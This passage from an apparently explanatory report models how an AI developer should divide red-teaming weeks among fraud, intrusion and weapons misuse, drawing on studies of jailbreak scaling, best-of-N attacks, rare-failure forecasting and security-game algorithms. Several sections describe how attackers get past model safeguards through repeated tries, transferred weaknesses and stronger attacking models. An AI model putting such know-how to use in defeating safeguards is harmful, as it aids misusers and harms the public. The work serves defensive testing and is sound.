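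*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats finding new kinds of failure like finding new animal species. After each test, its method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. In nearly 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, that chance started at about 0.15. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance had fallen below 0.1. Testers who sample ordinary use can therefore keep finding new kinds of failure for a long time.

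Their framework also lets a developer count a failure as new only if existing fixes wouldn't stop it. The curve would then reflect both discovery and repair, although the main experiment used a fixed list of failure types. The sessions came from ordinary users, whereas a misuser deliberately looks for the remaining failures.

### Repairs and shared fixes

There is little public evidence on repair. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI, a US government testing centre, found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. At Anthropic, findings from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute led to better filters and changes in the safeguards' design. The summary doesn't give the share of fixes that later withstood variations of the attacks, which is needed to estimate the curve.

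*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that reliably avoids the underlying harm. Kaur recommends reporting how often attacks from unfamiliar families succeed, alongside the results for known ones. A developer could check repairs similarly, by showing a second team the original weakness and asking it to find variations that still work.

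Some fixes protect against several categories of harm. If testers working on fraud find a universal jailbreak that also gets past the safeguards on intrusion, blocking it helps with both. Attackers benefit from the same overlap. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* that people can carry a newly found weakness from one kind of harm to another.

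But protection against one category of misuse often doesn't extend to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that it took about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Let $s$ be the share of a week's benefit that carries over to every other category. The curve then becomes

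$$p_i = 0.5 \times 2^{-\left(x_i + s\sum_{j \ne i} x_j\right)/4}.$$

Suppose the developer spends four weeks on fraud, which lowers its payoff to 1.5. If none of the benefit carries over to intrusion, intrusion is still worth 3, so a perfectly rational attacker switches to it. If a quarter carries over, intrusion is worth about 2 and the attacker still switches. Once the share that carries over, $s$, exceeds about 0.42, fraud remains the attacker's best option. A developer who ignored shared fixes could then predict a shift to intrusion that never happens. Testers could estimate $s$ by retesting the other categories after each important fix.

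### When testers find nothing

If testers spend four weeks testing the weapons category and find nothing to fix, an attacker's chance of success does not change. The developer may still have learned something, because a clean result is more likely if the category was already well protected, but it is also more likely if the testers weren't very good.

Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent test prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%. But a model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass the same test 59% of the time. The 0.57% limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

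When an expert adapts each probe to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many probes it includes. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model than against an acceptably safe one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, finding nothing would multiply those odds by only 1.5.

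For example, a developer might think it equally likely that a weapons attempt has a 0.5 or a 0.05 chance of success, for an average of 0.275. If Kaur's success rates apply to these two cases, a clean result from the first campaign lowers the average to 0.095, and one from the second lowers it to 0.23. Kaur suggests measuring a campaign's success rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but says developers almost never report this.

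A developer who used the curve to credit those four weeks would be counting protection that doesn't exist. The developer can use the curve to forecast the benefit of testing before it starts, but should afterwards replace that forecast with an estimate based on the fixes made and the strength of any clean results.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A behaviour too rare to appear in testing may still appear once millions of people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a rate of one in 100,000, a billion queries would produce 10,000 failures. Yet ordinary sampling takes impractically many queries to estimate probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language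 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appears in the test. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate from them to a larger number of queries. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the probability expected for the worst of $n$ queries, their method assumes that, for large $n$,

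$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx A\,n^{-k},$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the test results. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then predicts that the worst of 100,000 will succeed about once in 50. A test of 1,000 queries would make the model look far safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates, and the method underestimated the worst query's probability in 34% of forecasts across a range of test sizes, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

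They also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget between two models that wrote test queries. One model was better, but each of its queries cost 10 to 100 times as much. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better use of the budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more often successful model. This overall gain is modest, but accuracy rose to 79% when the choice mattered most, with the two results differing by more than a factor of 100.

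The experiments assumed that test queries and later queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. The models also stayed the same, so each forecast gives only one point on the curve relating red-teaming effort to protection. To plot the rest of the curve, a developer could save a copy of its model after each round of fixes and run the same forecast on every copy, using queries the red team hadn't seen.

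### Repeated attempts

An attempt in the example means a whole campaign, which may include many tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker has about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

Suppose a campaign of 90 tries has a 0.5 chance of success, so each try has a chance of about 0.8%. If testing halves the chance per try, the campaign's chance falls to 0.29. But an attacker who doubles the number of tries restores the 0.5 chance, at no more than twice the cost. For fraud, doubling would leave the attacker a payoff of at least 3, compared with 1.9 from staying at 90 tries. Testing that looks effective against a single try can therefore have much less effect on a persistent attacker whose tries are cheap.

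Real requests differ in difficulty, so a single success rate is a poor basis for forecasts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the rate vary between requests. If $R_n$ is the share of requests that have succeeded within $n$ attempts, they forecast the share at a larger number $N$ as

$$R_N \approx 1 - (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

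The constant α, estimated from how much the requests vary in difficulty, determines how quickly further attempts break the remaining requests. With α = 0.4, if 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, about 12% will remain unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a method that assumed each request's true success rate equalled its observed rate. In all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72%, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended systems. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so relying on single-attempt tests can lead developers to fix the wrong weakness.

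Attackers also differ in how reliable they need a jailbreak to be. *The Great Pretender* (2026) separates attacks that succeed at least once in a series from those that succeed every time. Someone seeking one set of dangerous instructions needs only one success, while an unattended scam operation may need the model to comply every time. A fix that makes a jailbreak unreliable could ruin the scam but do little to stop the person seeking instructions.

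Measuring the attacker's cost per success is one way to account for repeated attempts. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per harmful request by the success rate, and compares the result with and without a defence. In the example, four weeks of testing raise the cost per successful intrusion from 6 to 12, which equals the value of a success to the attacker.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates similar costs in dollars. Its testers found that the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. They found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, below an estimated $14,000.

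### Stronger attackers

A model can be hard for one attacker to misuse and easy for another. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using two automated methods meant to imitate human red-teamers. They removed the attacking models' safeguards so they wouldn't refuse. They compared success rates on 50 harmful requests with the models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

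More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured the gap δ by converting each model's test score $m$ to $\ln[m/(1-m)]$ and subtracting the target's value from the attacker's. The median of their fitted curves is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.5\,\delta - 0.7.$$

This gives a success rate of about 33% for evenly matched models. An attacker one unit ahead, roughly the difference between scoring 73% and 50%, succeeds about 69% of the time, and an attacker one unit behind succeeds about 10% of the time. If the same slope applied to the example, gaining one unit would raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.6, more than undoing four weeks of testing. A developer may therefore have to retest an unchanged model when a stronger open model gives misusers a better tool.

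A developer can't rely on greater capability to make its next model safer, though. Panfilov and colleagues excluded several early Llama models from the general trend because they were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted. Davies found only a weak relationship between capability and jailbreak resistance among the systems the institute studied, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.097$).

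### What attackers can observe

Misusers don't see the testing schedule, so they have to judge a category's defences by whether their own and other people's attempts are refused or succeed. Davies notes that a model can look robust in its published safety tests and still have users post examples of its toxic answers soon after release.

How fast attackers notice a new defence depends on how often they succeed. If a fraud's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, three failures in a row become more than three times as likely. But if the chance falls from 1% to 0.5%, even 100 failures in a row are weak evidence of the change. Frequent fraudsters may therefore notice new defences quickly, while someone working alone on a rare and difficult attack may not.

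The expected harm depends on whether the attacker notices that testing has changed the chances of success. Suppose the developer spends four weeks red-teaming fraud, and this doesn't lower the attacker's chance of success in other categories. A perfectly rational attacker who notices the change switches to intrusion, and the expected harm is 5. An attacker who still believes fraud has a 0.5 chance of success keeps trying it, and the expected harm is 0.25.

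Testing for weapons misuse reduces expected harm more if attackers know about it. Under quantal response at λ = 1, untested weapons attempts contribute 1.3 to expected harm. Four weeks of testing lower this to 0.65 if attackers don't notice, because the same number try but half as many succeed. If they do notice, almost none try, and the contribution falls below 0.005. The Kim proposal defends full visibility, the assumption that attackers see all testing, as conservative, but here it would make the developer much too optimistic if attackers didn't notice.

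In the usual security game, the attacker sees the defender's plan before choosing a target, but a defender may not know whether an attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proves that the defender's best plan against a watching attacker is also an equilibrium plan when both sides choose at the same time, as long as any resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any smaller part of that group. Under that condition, the defender can use the same plan in both cases.

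A developer can't count on the same result, because the proof assumes a perfectly rational attacker who picks a single target. Korzhyk and colleagues found that the result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets. Misusers can attempt both fraud and intrusion, and they choose imperfectly. A developer could instead compare forecasts in which attackers respond to the new chances of success, the old ones or something in between, and use reports of misuse after release to see which forecast fits best.

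## How is the best allocation against a noisy attacker computed?

The developer wants the allocation that leaves the least expected harm. An attacker chooses category $i$ with probability $q_i$, succeeds with probability $p_i$ and then causes harm $H_i$. If the developer spends $x_i$ weeks on each category and has $B$ weeks in all, the problem is

$$\min_{x}\; J(x) = \sum_i q_i(x)\,p_i(x_i)\,H_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le B,\; x_i \ge 0.$$

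When fixes don't carry over between categories, an attack's chance of success depends only on the weeks spent on its category. But the probability that the attacker chooses that category depends on the whole allocation, because the logit formula compares the payoffs of all the options. A week spent on fraud therefore also changes the number of intrusion and weapons attempts.

### Direct gains and displacement

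Testing a category lowers the harm from attackers who still choose it, and it also makes some attackers choose something else. Calculus separates the two effects. A small fall in $p_i$ lowers the attacker's payoff by $G_i$ times as much, where $G_i$ is the gain from a success. Under the logit formula, raising the payoff of option $i$ raises its own probability at the rate $\lambda q_i(1-q_i)$ and lowers that of each other option $j$ at the rate $\lambda q_i q_j$. Adding up the changes in harm gives

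$$-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \underbrace{|p_i'|\,q_i\,H_i}_{\text{direct gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{|p_i'|\,q_i\,\lambda G_i\,(p_i H_i - J)}_{\text{displacement}},$$

where $|p_i'|$ is the rate at which testing lowers the chance of success. *Beyond Best Response* splits the gradient in the same way.

The direct gain is never negative. The displacement term is positive if an attempt in the category does more harm than the average attacker, $J$, and negative if it does less. In the invented example at λ = 1, the first moments of testing reduce expected harm at these rates per week:

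| Category | Direct gain | Displacement | Net reduction in harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 0.06 | −1.52 | −1.46 |
| Intrusion | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Weapons | 0.23 | 2.19 | 2.42 |

The rates change quickly. The first full week on weapons lowers expected harm by about 1.1, less than half of what the initial rate would give, because the first few days drive most weapons attackers away.

Testing fraud increases total harm. A fraud attempt has an expected harm of 0.5, while attackers who leave fraud cause 9.1 on average. Most of them turn to intrusion, but about one in 22 turns to weapons, and that group accounts for half of the 9.1. If former fraudsters never turned to weapons, which may be more realistic, they would cause about half as much harm, which is still more than the 0.5 from fraud.

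### Dividing the eight weeks

With the testing curve used earlier, in which four weeks halve a category's chance of success, the eight weeks give these results at λ = 1:

| Weeks on fraud / intrusion / weapons | Fraud | Intrusion | Weapons | No attempt | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 71% | 26% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.97 |
| 8 / 0 / 0 | 5% | 86% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.58 |
| 0 / 8 / 0 | 96% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.25 |
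| 0 / 0 / 8 | 72% | 27% | under 0.001% | 1.3% | 1.69 |
| 2.7 / 2.7 / 2.7 | 73% | 19% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 0.94 |
| 0 / 4 / 4 | 96% | 1.8% | 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.53 |
| 0.6 / 4.3 / 3.1 | 95% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 2.8% | 0.51 |

Spending everything on the most common form of misuse would nearly triple the expected harm. Spending everything on the most severe form helps but leaves no time for intrusion, and an even split does better. The last row shows roughly the best allocation found by numerical search. At that allocation, an extra week on any category would reduce harm by the same amount, about 0.03, so the developer gains nothing by moving time between categories.

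The developer doesn't need to find the optimum exactly. Four weeks each on intrusion and weapons is only 0.02 worse, while a plan that neglects either category is several times worse. If attackers never notice the testing and keep choosing as they did before, the four-and-four plan is still very close to the best one, although it only lowers expected harm to about 1.7.

All the good plans in the table put almost no effort into fraud, so that attackers have an attractive option that does relatively little damage. Under the best plan, 95% of attackers attempt fraud, and the harm from fraud rises from 0.36 to 0.43 per attacker. This makes sense only if those attackers would otherwise have attempted something worse. If most fraudsters would never try anything else, the plan exposes more people to scams without preventing intrusions. A developer should have some evidence that attackers would switch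 to fraud before deliberately leaving it weakly defended.

### Searching for the best allocation

With three categories, a computer can try every allocation, because there are only 3,321 ways to divide eight weeks in steps of a tenth of a week. With ten categories there are more than 600 billion, so the developer needs a better method.

An alternative is to start with any allocation and keep moving in the direction that reduces expected harm fastest. This is guaranteed to work if the function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, because then any low point is the lowest. Expected harm under quantal response isn't convex, so the search can stop at one low point and miss a lower one elsewhere. In the example, expected harm is 2.97 with no testing and 8.58 with eight weeks on fraud, for an average of 5.78. If the function were convex, expected harm at the halfway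 point of four weeks on fraud would be no higher than that average, but it is 7.59.

One response is to search from many starting points and keep the best result. Yang and colleagues, whose 2013 work on human attackers is discussed above, called this method BRQR, for Best Response to Quantal Response, and used 300 random starts. More starts make it more likely that the search finds the best allocation, but the user can't tell whether it has.

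Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, replaced the search for an allocation with a series of yes-or-no questions about the result. Adapted to the developer's problem, each question is whether any affordable allocation brings expected harm down to some number $r$. Expected harm is a fraction, with

$$N = \sum_i e^{\lambda U_i}\,p_i H_i \quad \text{and} \quad D = 1 + \sum_i e^{\lambda U_i}$$

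as numerator and denominator. The 1 stands for the attacker who makes no attempt. Since $D$ is positive, $N/D \le r$ exactly when

$$N - rD = \sum_i e^{\lambda U_i}(p_i H_i - r) - r \le 0.$$

This removes the division and gives each category its own term. The computer finds the allocation that minimizes the left side and checks the sign of that minimum. In the example, the search could start with a range from 0 to 2.97 and try the midpoint, 1.49. Some allocation achieves that, so the answer lies in the lower half, and the next trial is 0.74. Each trial halves the range, so nine trials narrow it to less than 0.01.

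Each question still involves a function that isn't convex in the weeks of testing. The first of the paper's two algorithms, GOSAQ, solves this with a change of variables. In the developer's version, the new variable is the attacker's weight on each option, $y_i = e^{\lambda U_i}$. The chance of success is then

$$p_i = \frac{\ln(y_i)/\lambda + C_i}{G_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the attacker's cost, and each category's term becomes a positive multiple of $y_i \ln y_i$ plus a multiple of $y_i$. That is convex. With the testing curve in the example, the set of affordable allocations is also convex in the new variables, so ordinary convex optimisation answers each question reliably. A curve of a different shape could break this property, as could fixes that help several categories at once.

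The second algorithm, PASAQ, approximates each category's curve by $K$ straight segments. This produces a mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear formulas with yes-or-no variables and can be solved with standard software. One part of the error limit shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and the other depends on how finely the binary search narrows its range. PASAQ can also handle restrictions on how resources combine, such as the requirement that an air marshal's flights connect. A developer faces similar restrictions if it hires outside teams in month-long blocks, or if a team covers only certain pairs of categories.

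Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 50 random games for each setting, with up to 1,000 targets. BRQR was the slowest, and its solutions got worse quickly as the number of targets grew. With more than ten segments, PASAQ's solutions were nearly as good as GOSAQ's. When assignments were restricted, GOSAQ slowed exponentially and lost its guarantee, while PASAQ took less than four minutes for 200 targets and 12,000 permitted assignments. The US Coast Guard has used PASAQ to plan patrols in the port of Boston. Computing time would not be a problem for a developer with a few dozen threat categories.

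The yes-or-no approach is a version of Dinkelbach's method, a 1967 technique for optimising fractions. Černý, Lisý and colleagues (2020), in *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium*, extended it from security games to any two-player game where each side has finitely many actions. They conjectured that the number of local optima can grow in proportion to the number of attacker actions, and confirmed this numerically for games with up to 100 actions. In their tests, the new algorithm was up to 25.5 times faster than a single run of gradient search. In large enough games with the logit formula, gradient search couldn't match the new algorithm's solutions even when given 153 times as long.

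They also proved that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, noise in the attacker's choices never hurts a defender who plans for it. In other games noise can hurt the defender, as in the example.

The best allocation is harder to compute when there are several types of attacker, because expected harm is then a sum of fractions and a single yes-or-no question no longer removes the division. Pham, Duong and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Approaches for Binary-Continuous Sum-of-ratios Optimization*, also use straight segments and obtain an error limit proportional to $1/K$. Their method allows almost any smooth relationship between spending and payoffs, so it would suit testing with diminishing returns. It also allows yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to set up a testing programme for a category. They list security games as an application, but their experiments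 were about locating facilities and pricing products.

The other extension is to attacks in several stages, such as getting past a safeguard, writing malware and then breaking into a network. *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the best commitment in sequential games is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The paper also gives an approximation with a limited error. A developer can avoid the problem by treating a whole campaign as one attempt, as the example does, but then can't use the model to decide which stage to defend.

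### Dividing one category's budget

After allocating money to a category, the developer still has to choose between automated tests, human red-teamers and staff who respond to incidents. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this choice as a race to find a single weakness. The defender finds it at rate $m$, and the attacker finds it at a rate that depends on how much effort the attacker puts in. If the attacker finds it first, the exploit works until the defender repairs the weakness, which happens at rate $\mu$.

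A perfectly rational attacker gives up when

$$m\mu \ge \theta,$$

where θ is higher if a working exploit is more valuable or easier to search for, and lower if searching costs more. Doubling the speed of discovery and doubling the speed of repair therefore do equally much to deter an attack. Below the threshold, the chance of compromise is $1 - \sqrt{m\mu/\theta}$. A defender a quarter of the way to the threshold still faces a 50% chance of compromise, and one halfway there a 29% chance.

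Automated tests and human red-teamers both add to the same discovery rate in this model, so the defender should buy whichever provides more discovery per dollar. Incident response instead shortens a compromise that has already happened. The defender does best by funding each activity until another dollar would prevent only a dollar's worth of harm, after allowing for the attacker's change in effort. This may mean stopping short of full deterrence if it would cost more than the harm it prevented.

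The advice to choose the cheaper kind of testing is weaker than it looks, because the game contains only one weakness and both human and automated testers can find it. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the two kinds of testers have different blind spots. With only one opportunity, the attacker in the game also cannot shift to other categories. The model would help a developer divide the weeks already assigned to intrusion, once it had estimates of the discovery and repair rates.

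### Planning for a perfectly rational attacker

A developer who believed that attackers were perfectly rational would expect a harm of only 0.5 with no testing, all of it from fraud. Testing fraud could reduce the harm further as long as fraud remained the attacker's best option, so the developer would also have to test intrusion to make it less attractive. The best division is about 5.5 weeks on fraud and 2.5 on intrusion, which makes both worth 0.92 to the attacker. If the attacker breaks the tie in the developer's favour and commits fraud, expected harm falls to 0.19.

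Against the noisy attacker at λ = 1, the same plan leads to an expected harm of 15.5, more than five times the harm with no testing. The plan makes fraud and intrusion so unrewarding that 14% of attackers attempt weapons, which it leaves untested. With the plan designed for λ = 1, expected harm rises much less when the assumption about the attacker is wrong. A perfectly rational attacker facing that plan would commit fraud, with an expected harm of 0.45.

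The problem remains even if attackers are almost perfectly rational. As λ grows, weapons attempts disappear, but fraud and intrusion are still exactly tied, so an attacker with any noise splits evenly between them. Expected harm is then about 1.7, nine times what the developer had counted on. Making fraud slightly more attractive breaks the tie for a perfectly rational attacker, but a noisy one responds only to payoff differences that are large compared with $1/\lambda$. At λ = 1, the developer needs a payoff gap of about 3.7 to make fraud about 40 times as likely as intrusion.

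A perfectly rational attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible calls for a different plan. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, describe a defender with two sites, where a successful attack costs 1 at the first and $A$ at the second. Spending $r$ on the first site and $R-r$ on the second reduces the chances of success to $e^{-r}$ and $e^{-(R-r)}$. The attacker goes wherever the expected loss is larger, so the defender should make the two equal if possible:

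$$e^{-r} = A\,e^{-(R-r)}, \qquad r = \frac{R - \ln A}{2}.$$

In the eight-week example, the same principle puts all eight weeks into weapons, because even after that much testing a weapons attempt has an expected harm of 25, compared with 5 for untested intrusion. Against the noisy attacker, this plan leaves an expected harm of 1.69, more than three times the harm under the best plan. Planning against either version of the perfect attacker therefore leads the developer to neglect a category that matters. The noise in Azim and Abdallah's main analysis affects the defender's choices, so their results don't show how a noisy attacker changes the allocation.

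### Ties in a computer network

*Beyond Best Response* is the most detailed recent test of planning for noisy attackers. In its games, the defender places a decoy in a computer network at random, with probabilities the attacker can see. The attacker then picks one machine or device, and the attack succeeds unless the decoy is there, in which case the defender catches the attacker.

The smaller network has eight nodes, five of them computer systems and three physical devices such as an industrial controller. The larger one has 16, with backups and twins of the same systems. The researchers based the payoffs on real software vulnerabilities and two versions of a standard severity scale, which gave them four games across the two networks. They compared a plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker with plans designed for noisy ones.

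For moderately rational attackers, the noisy-attacker plan mostly didn't spread its decoys more widely than the other plan, though the researchers had expected it to. In the 16-node game with the newer severity scores, both plans covered the same five machines in almost the same proportions. The machines were three copies of a server with the Log4Shell vulnerability and two network gateways.

The difference came from ties. The perfect-rationality plan makes the five machines equally attractive, then assumes that the attacker will choose the one that suits the defender best. Suppose $T$ is the set of tied targets and $D_t$ is the defender's payoff if the attacker chooses target $t$. The plan counts on the best of these payoffs, but an almost perfectly rational noisy attacker delivers their average. The plan is therefore too optimistic by

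$$\Delta = \max_{t \in T} D_t - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} D_t.$$

In the main game, the defender's predicted payoff under the perfect-rationality plan was −76.92 points, but the defender received between −77.41 and −77.45 against logit attackers, a shortfall of about half a point. The noisy-attacker plan adjusted its probabilities to account for attackers splitting among tied targets. With the older severity scores, the perfect-rationality plan tied nine targets with payoffs ranging from −63.1 to −91.7, and the shortfall was about 17 points. The loss from ignoring ties therefore depends on how much the tied targets differ for the defender. It could be large for AI misuse, since the tied categories in the example have expected harms of 0.19 and 3.3.

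The best allocation was easy to compute in these networks. Gradient search from 50 random starts took less than a second in total, and nearly all the starts reached the same answer to within 0.01 points. BRQR did less well in large games, but these networks had at most 16 nodes.

Putting the whole decoy budget on the most valuable target did worse than every other plan in all four games, including a uniform random one, because attackers chose other targets. The same five machines ranked as most critical, in the same order, whether the researchers assumed a perfect attacker or a noisy one. In these games, a defender could rank the targets without knowing how rational attackers were, and needed the choice model only to decide how much of the budget to put on each.

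### When the model of the attacker is wrong

A developer will never know λ exactly, so the researchers designed plans for six values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each plan against attackers with each of those values. In all 144 comparisons across four games, the noisy-attacker plan scored higher than the perfect-rationality plan. In the main game the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points, with an average of 0.19, on a total of about −77.

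They then tested the plan designed for λ = 2, unchanged, against 18 simulated attackers, many of whom didn't follow the logit rule. Some had normally distributed errors of the same size. Others accepted any target within half a point of the best, choosing among these either at random or in the way that hurt the defender most. The plan won against 12 of the 18, including every attacker of these kinds. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against the attacker who chose the near-tie that was worst for the defender.

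Two results were near ties, and the plan lost the other four by 0.12 to 0.24 points. One loss was against a level-1 attacker, who assumes that protection is random. The other three were against attackers who pick the single best target most of the time and otherwise choose at random. All four remained losses when the researchers rebuilt the game with eight other settings. Hedging does slightly worse against an attacker who usually picks one best option and breaks ties the way the perfect-rationality plan assumes.

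That pattern may not hold for a developer whose categories differ greatly in severity. In the eight-week example, suppose an attacker picks the best option 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among all four. The plan designed for λ = 1 has an expected harm of 1.9, while the plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker has 2.8, even if the attacker breaks every tie in the developer's favor. Random choices do more harm in this example because a quarter of them are weapons attempts.

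The headline result of *Beyond Best Response* is a gain of 46% to 175% over the perfect-rationality plan. It comes from a separate exercise with 25 combinations of rewards, penalties and costs, and the noisy-attacker plan did better in all 25. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the point gains reported elsewhere in the paper. In the main game, the λ = 2 plan improves the average by about 0.2 points on −77, or 0.25%. The exercise includes a group with the same reward and penalty multipliers as the main game, and the smallest gain in that group is 77%. Even in the game with nine tied targets, the gain is roughly 14 points on −80, or 18%.

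The exercise rescales the payoffs for each combination, which may explain some of the difference. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the scale. Adding 70 to every payoff in the main game would change −77 to −7 and multiply the percentage by 11, without changing anyone's choices. The point gains are therefore the better guide, and in the main game they are small. The researchers describe the absolute margins as modest and emphasise their consistency.

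A defender who doesn't trust any one value of λ can plan for all six. The researchers tried one plan that did best on average and another that did best in the worst case, and the two plans were practically identical. Both scored within a few hundredths of a point of the λ = 2 plan against the least rational attackers, and beat it by about a tenth of a point against the most rational ones. For a defender who wants to use a single value, the researchers suggest λ = 5, but only for payoffs on the scale of those in their games.

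Misjudging λ matters more in the eight-week example. If the true value is 0.5, a good plan allocates about three weeks to intrusion and five to weapons and leaves an expected harm of 1.02, while the plan designed for λ = 1 leaves 1.55. If the developer plans for 0.5 and the true value is 1, expected harm is 0.57 instead of 0.51. Overestimating the attacker's rationality does more harm here because it leaves too little time for the category that only a confused or unusual attacker would choose. A developer who is unsure should lean towards a lower λ.

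The tests simulated every attacker with a formula. The games lasted one round, so nobody learned from earlier attempts, and both networks used the same eight vulnerabilities. The 144 wins are good evidence that a plan for noisy attackers is safer than one that depends on favourable ties, but we can't tell from them whether people who misuse AI systems choose in any of the simulated ways.

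## Where do estimates of a misuser's costs and benefits come from?

The best allocation in the eight-week example depends on invented gains and costs. A real developer has to estimate them for people it will mostly never meet, who have good reasons to hide their goals and abilities.

### The parts of a payoff

A misuser may gain money, status among peers or progress towards an ideological goal. The attempt takes time, skill and materials whether or not it works, and it may end in arrest. If $G_i$ is the gain from a success, $E_i$ the value of the effort and materials, $d_i$ the chance of getting caught and $L_i$ the loss from getting caught, the expected payoff is

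$$U_i = p_i G_i - E_i - d_i L_i.$$

The earlier calculations combined the last two terms into a single cost, $C_i$. The costs in the example could break down like this:

| | Fraud | Intrusion | Weapons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effort and materials | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of getting caught | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Loss if caught | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total expected cost | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The breakdown is useful because different events change different parts. A better AI model might reduce the effort of a weapons attempt from 4 to 2, which would raise its expected payoff from 0 to 2. At λ = 1 and with no testing, the share of attackers who choose weapons would then rise from 1.3% to 8.9%. An increase in the chance of arrest from 20% to about 27% would reverse both changes.

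Attackers also compare an attempt with what they could do without the AI system. Suppose a fraudster could hire human callers and expect a payoff of 3. Before testing, AI-assisted fraud has an expected payoff of 4, so the system adds only 1. After two weeks of testing, that payoff falls to 2.5, and a perfectly rational fraudster hires human callers instead. The developer has stopped this misuse of its system, but the victims may be no safer. Someone attempting a weapons attack may have no comparable alternative, so a developer should estimate the value of the attacker's best alternative separately for each category of misuse.

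Two attackers who agree on every figure can still choose differently, because some people dislike risk more than others. Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021), in *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, ran real malware on a small test network and measured how often detectors caught it. Ransomware escaped about 0.3% of the time, compared with 6% for a keylogger, which records what people type. They then assumed that an attacker values a prize of size $v$ at

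$$u(v) = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha v}}{\alpha},$$

where α is positive for people who avoid risk and negative for people who seek it. An attacker with α = 0.04 would choose ransomware only if it was worth at least 64 times as much as the keylogger. For one with α = −0.04, 16 times was enough. An attacker indifferent to risk would need about 24 times. Galinkin and colleagues chose the values of α themselves, so the study shows how much risk attitudes could matter but not which attitudes criminals have. Detection in their model also costs the attacker only the prize, with no punishment.

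Harm to the public is easier to estimate than most of these quantities, but using it in place of the attacker's gain would seriously misdirect the testing in the example. If the developer counted each unit of harm as a unit of gain, a weapons attempt would appear to be worth $0.5 \times 200 - 10 = 90$ to the attacker, and fraud would appear to lose money. The model would then predict almost nothing but weapons attempts, and the developer would spend all eight weeks on them, leaving intrusion untested.

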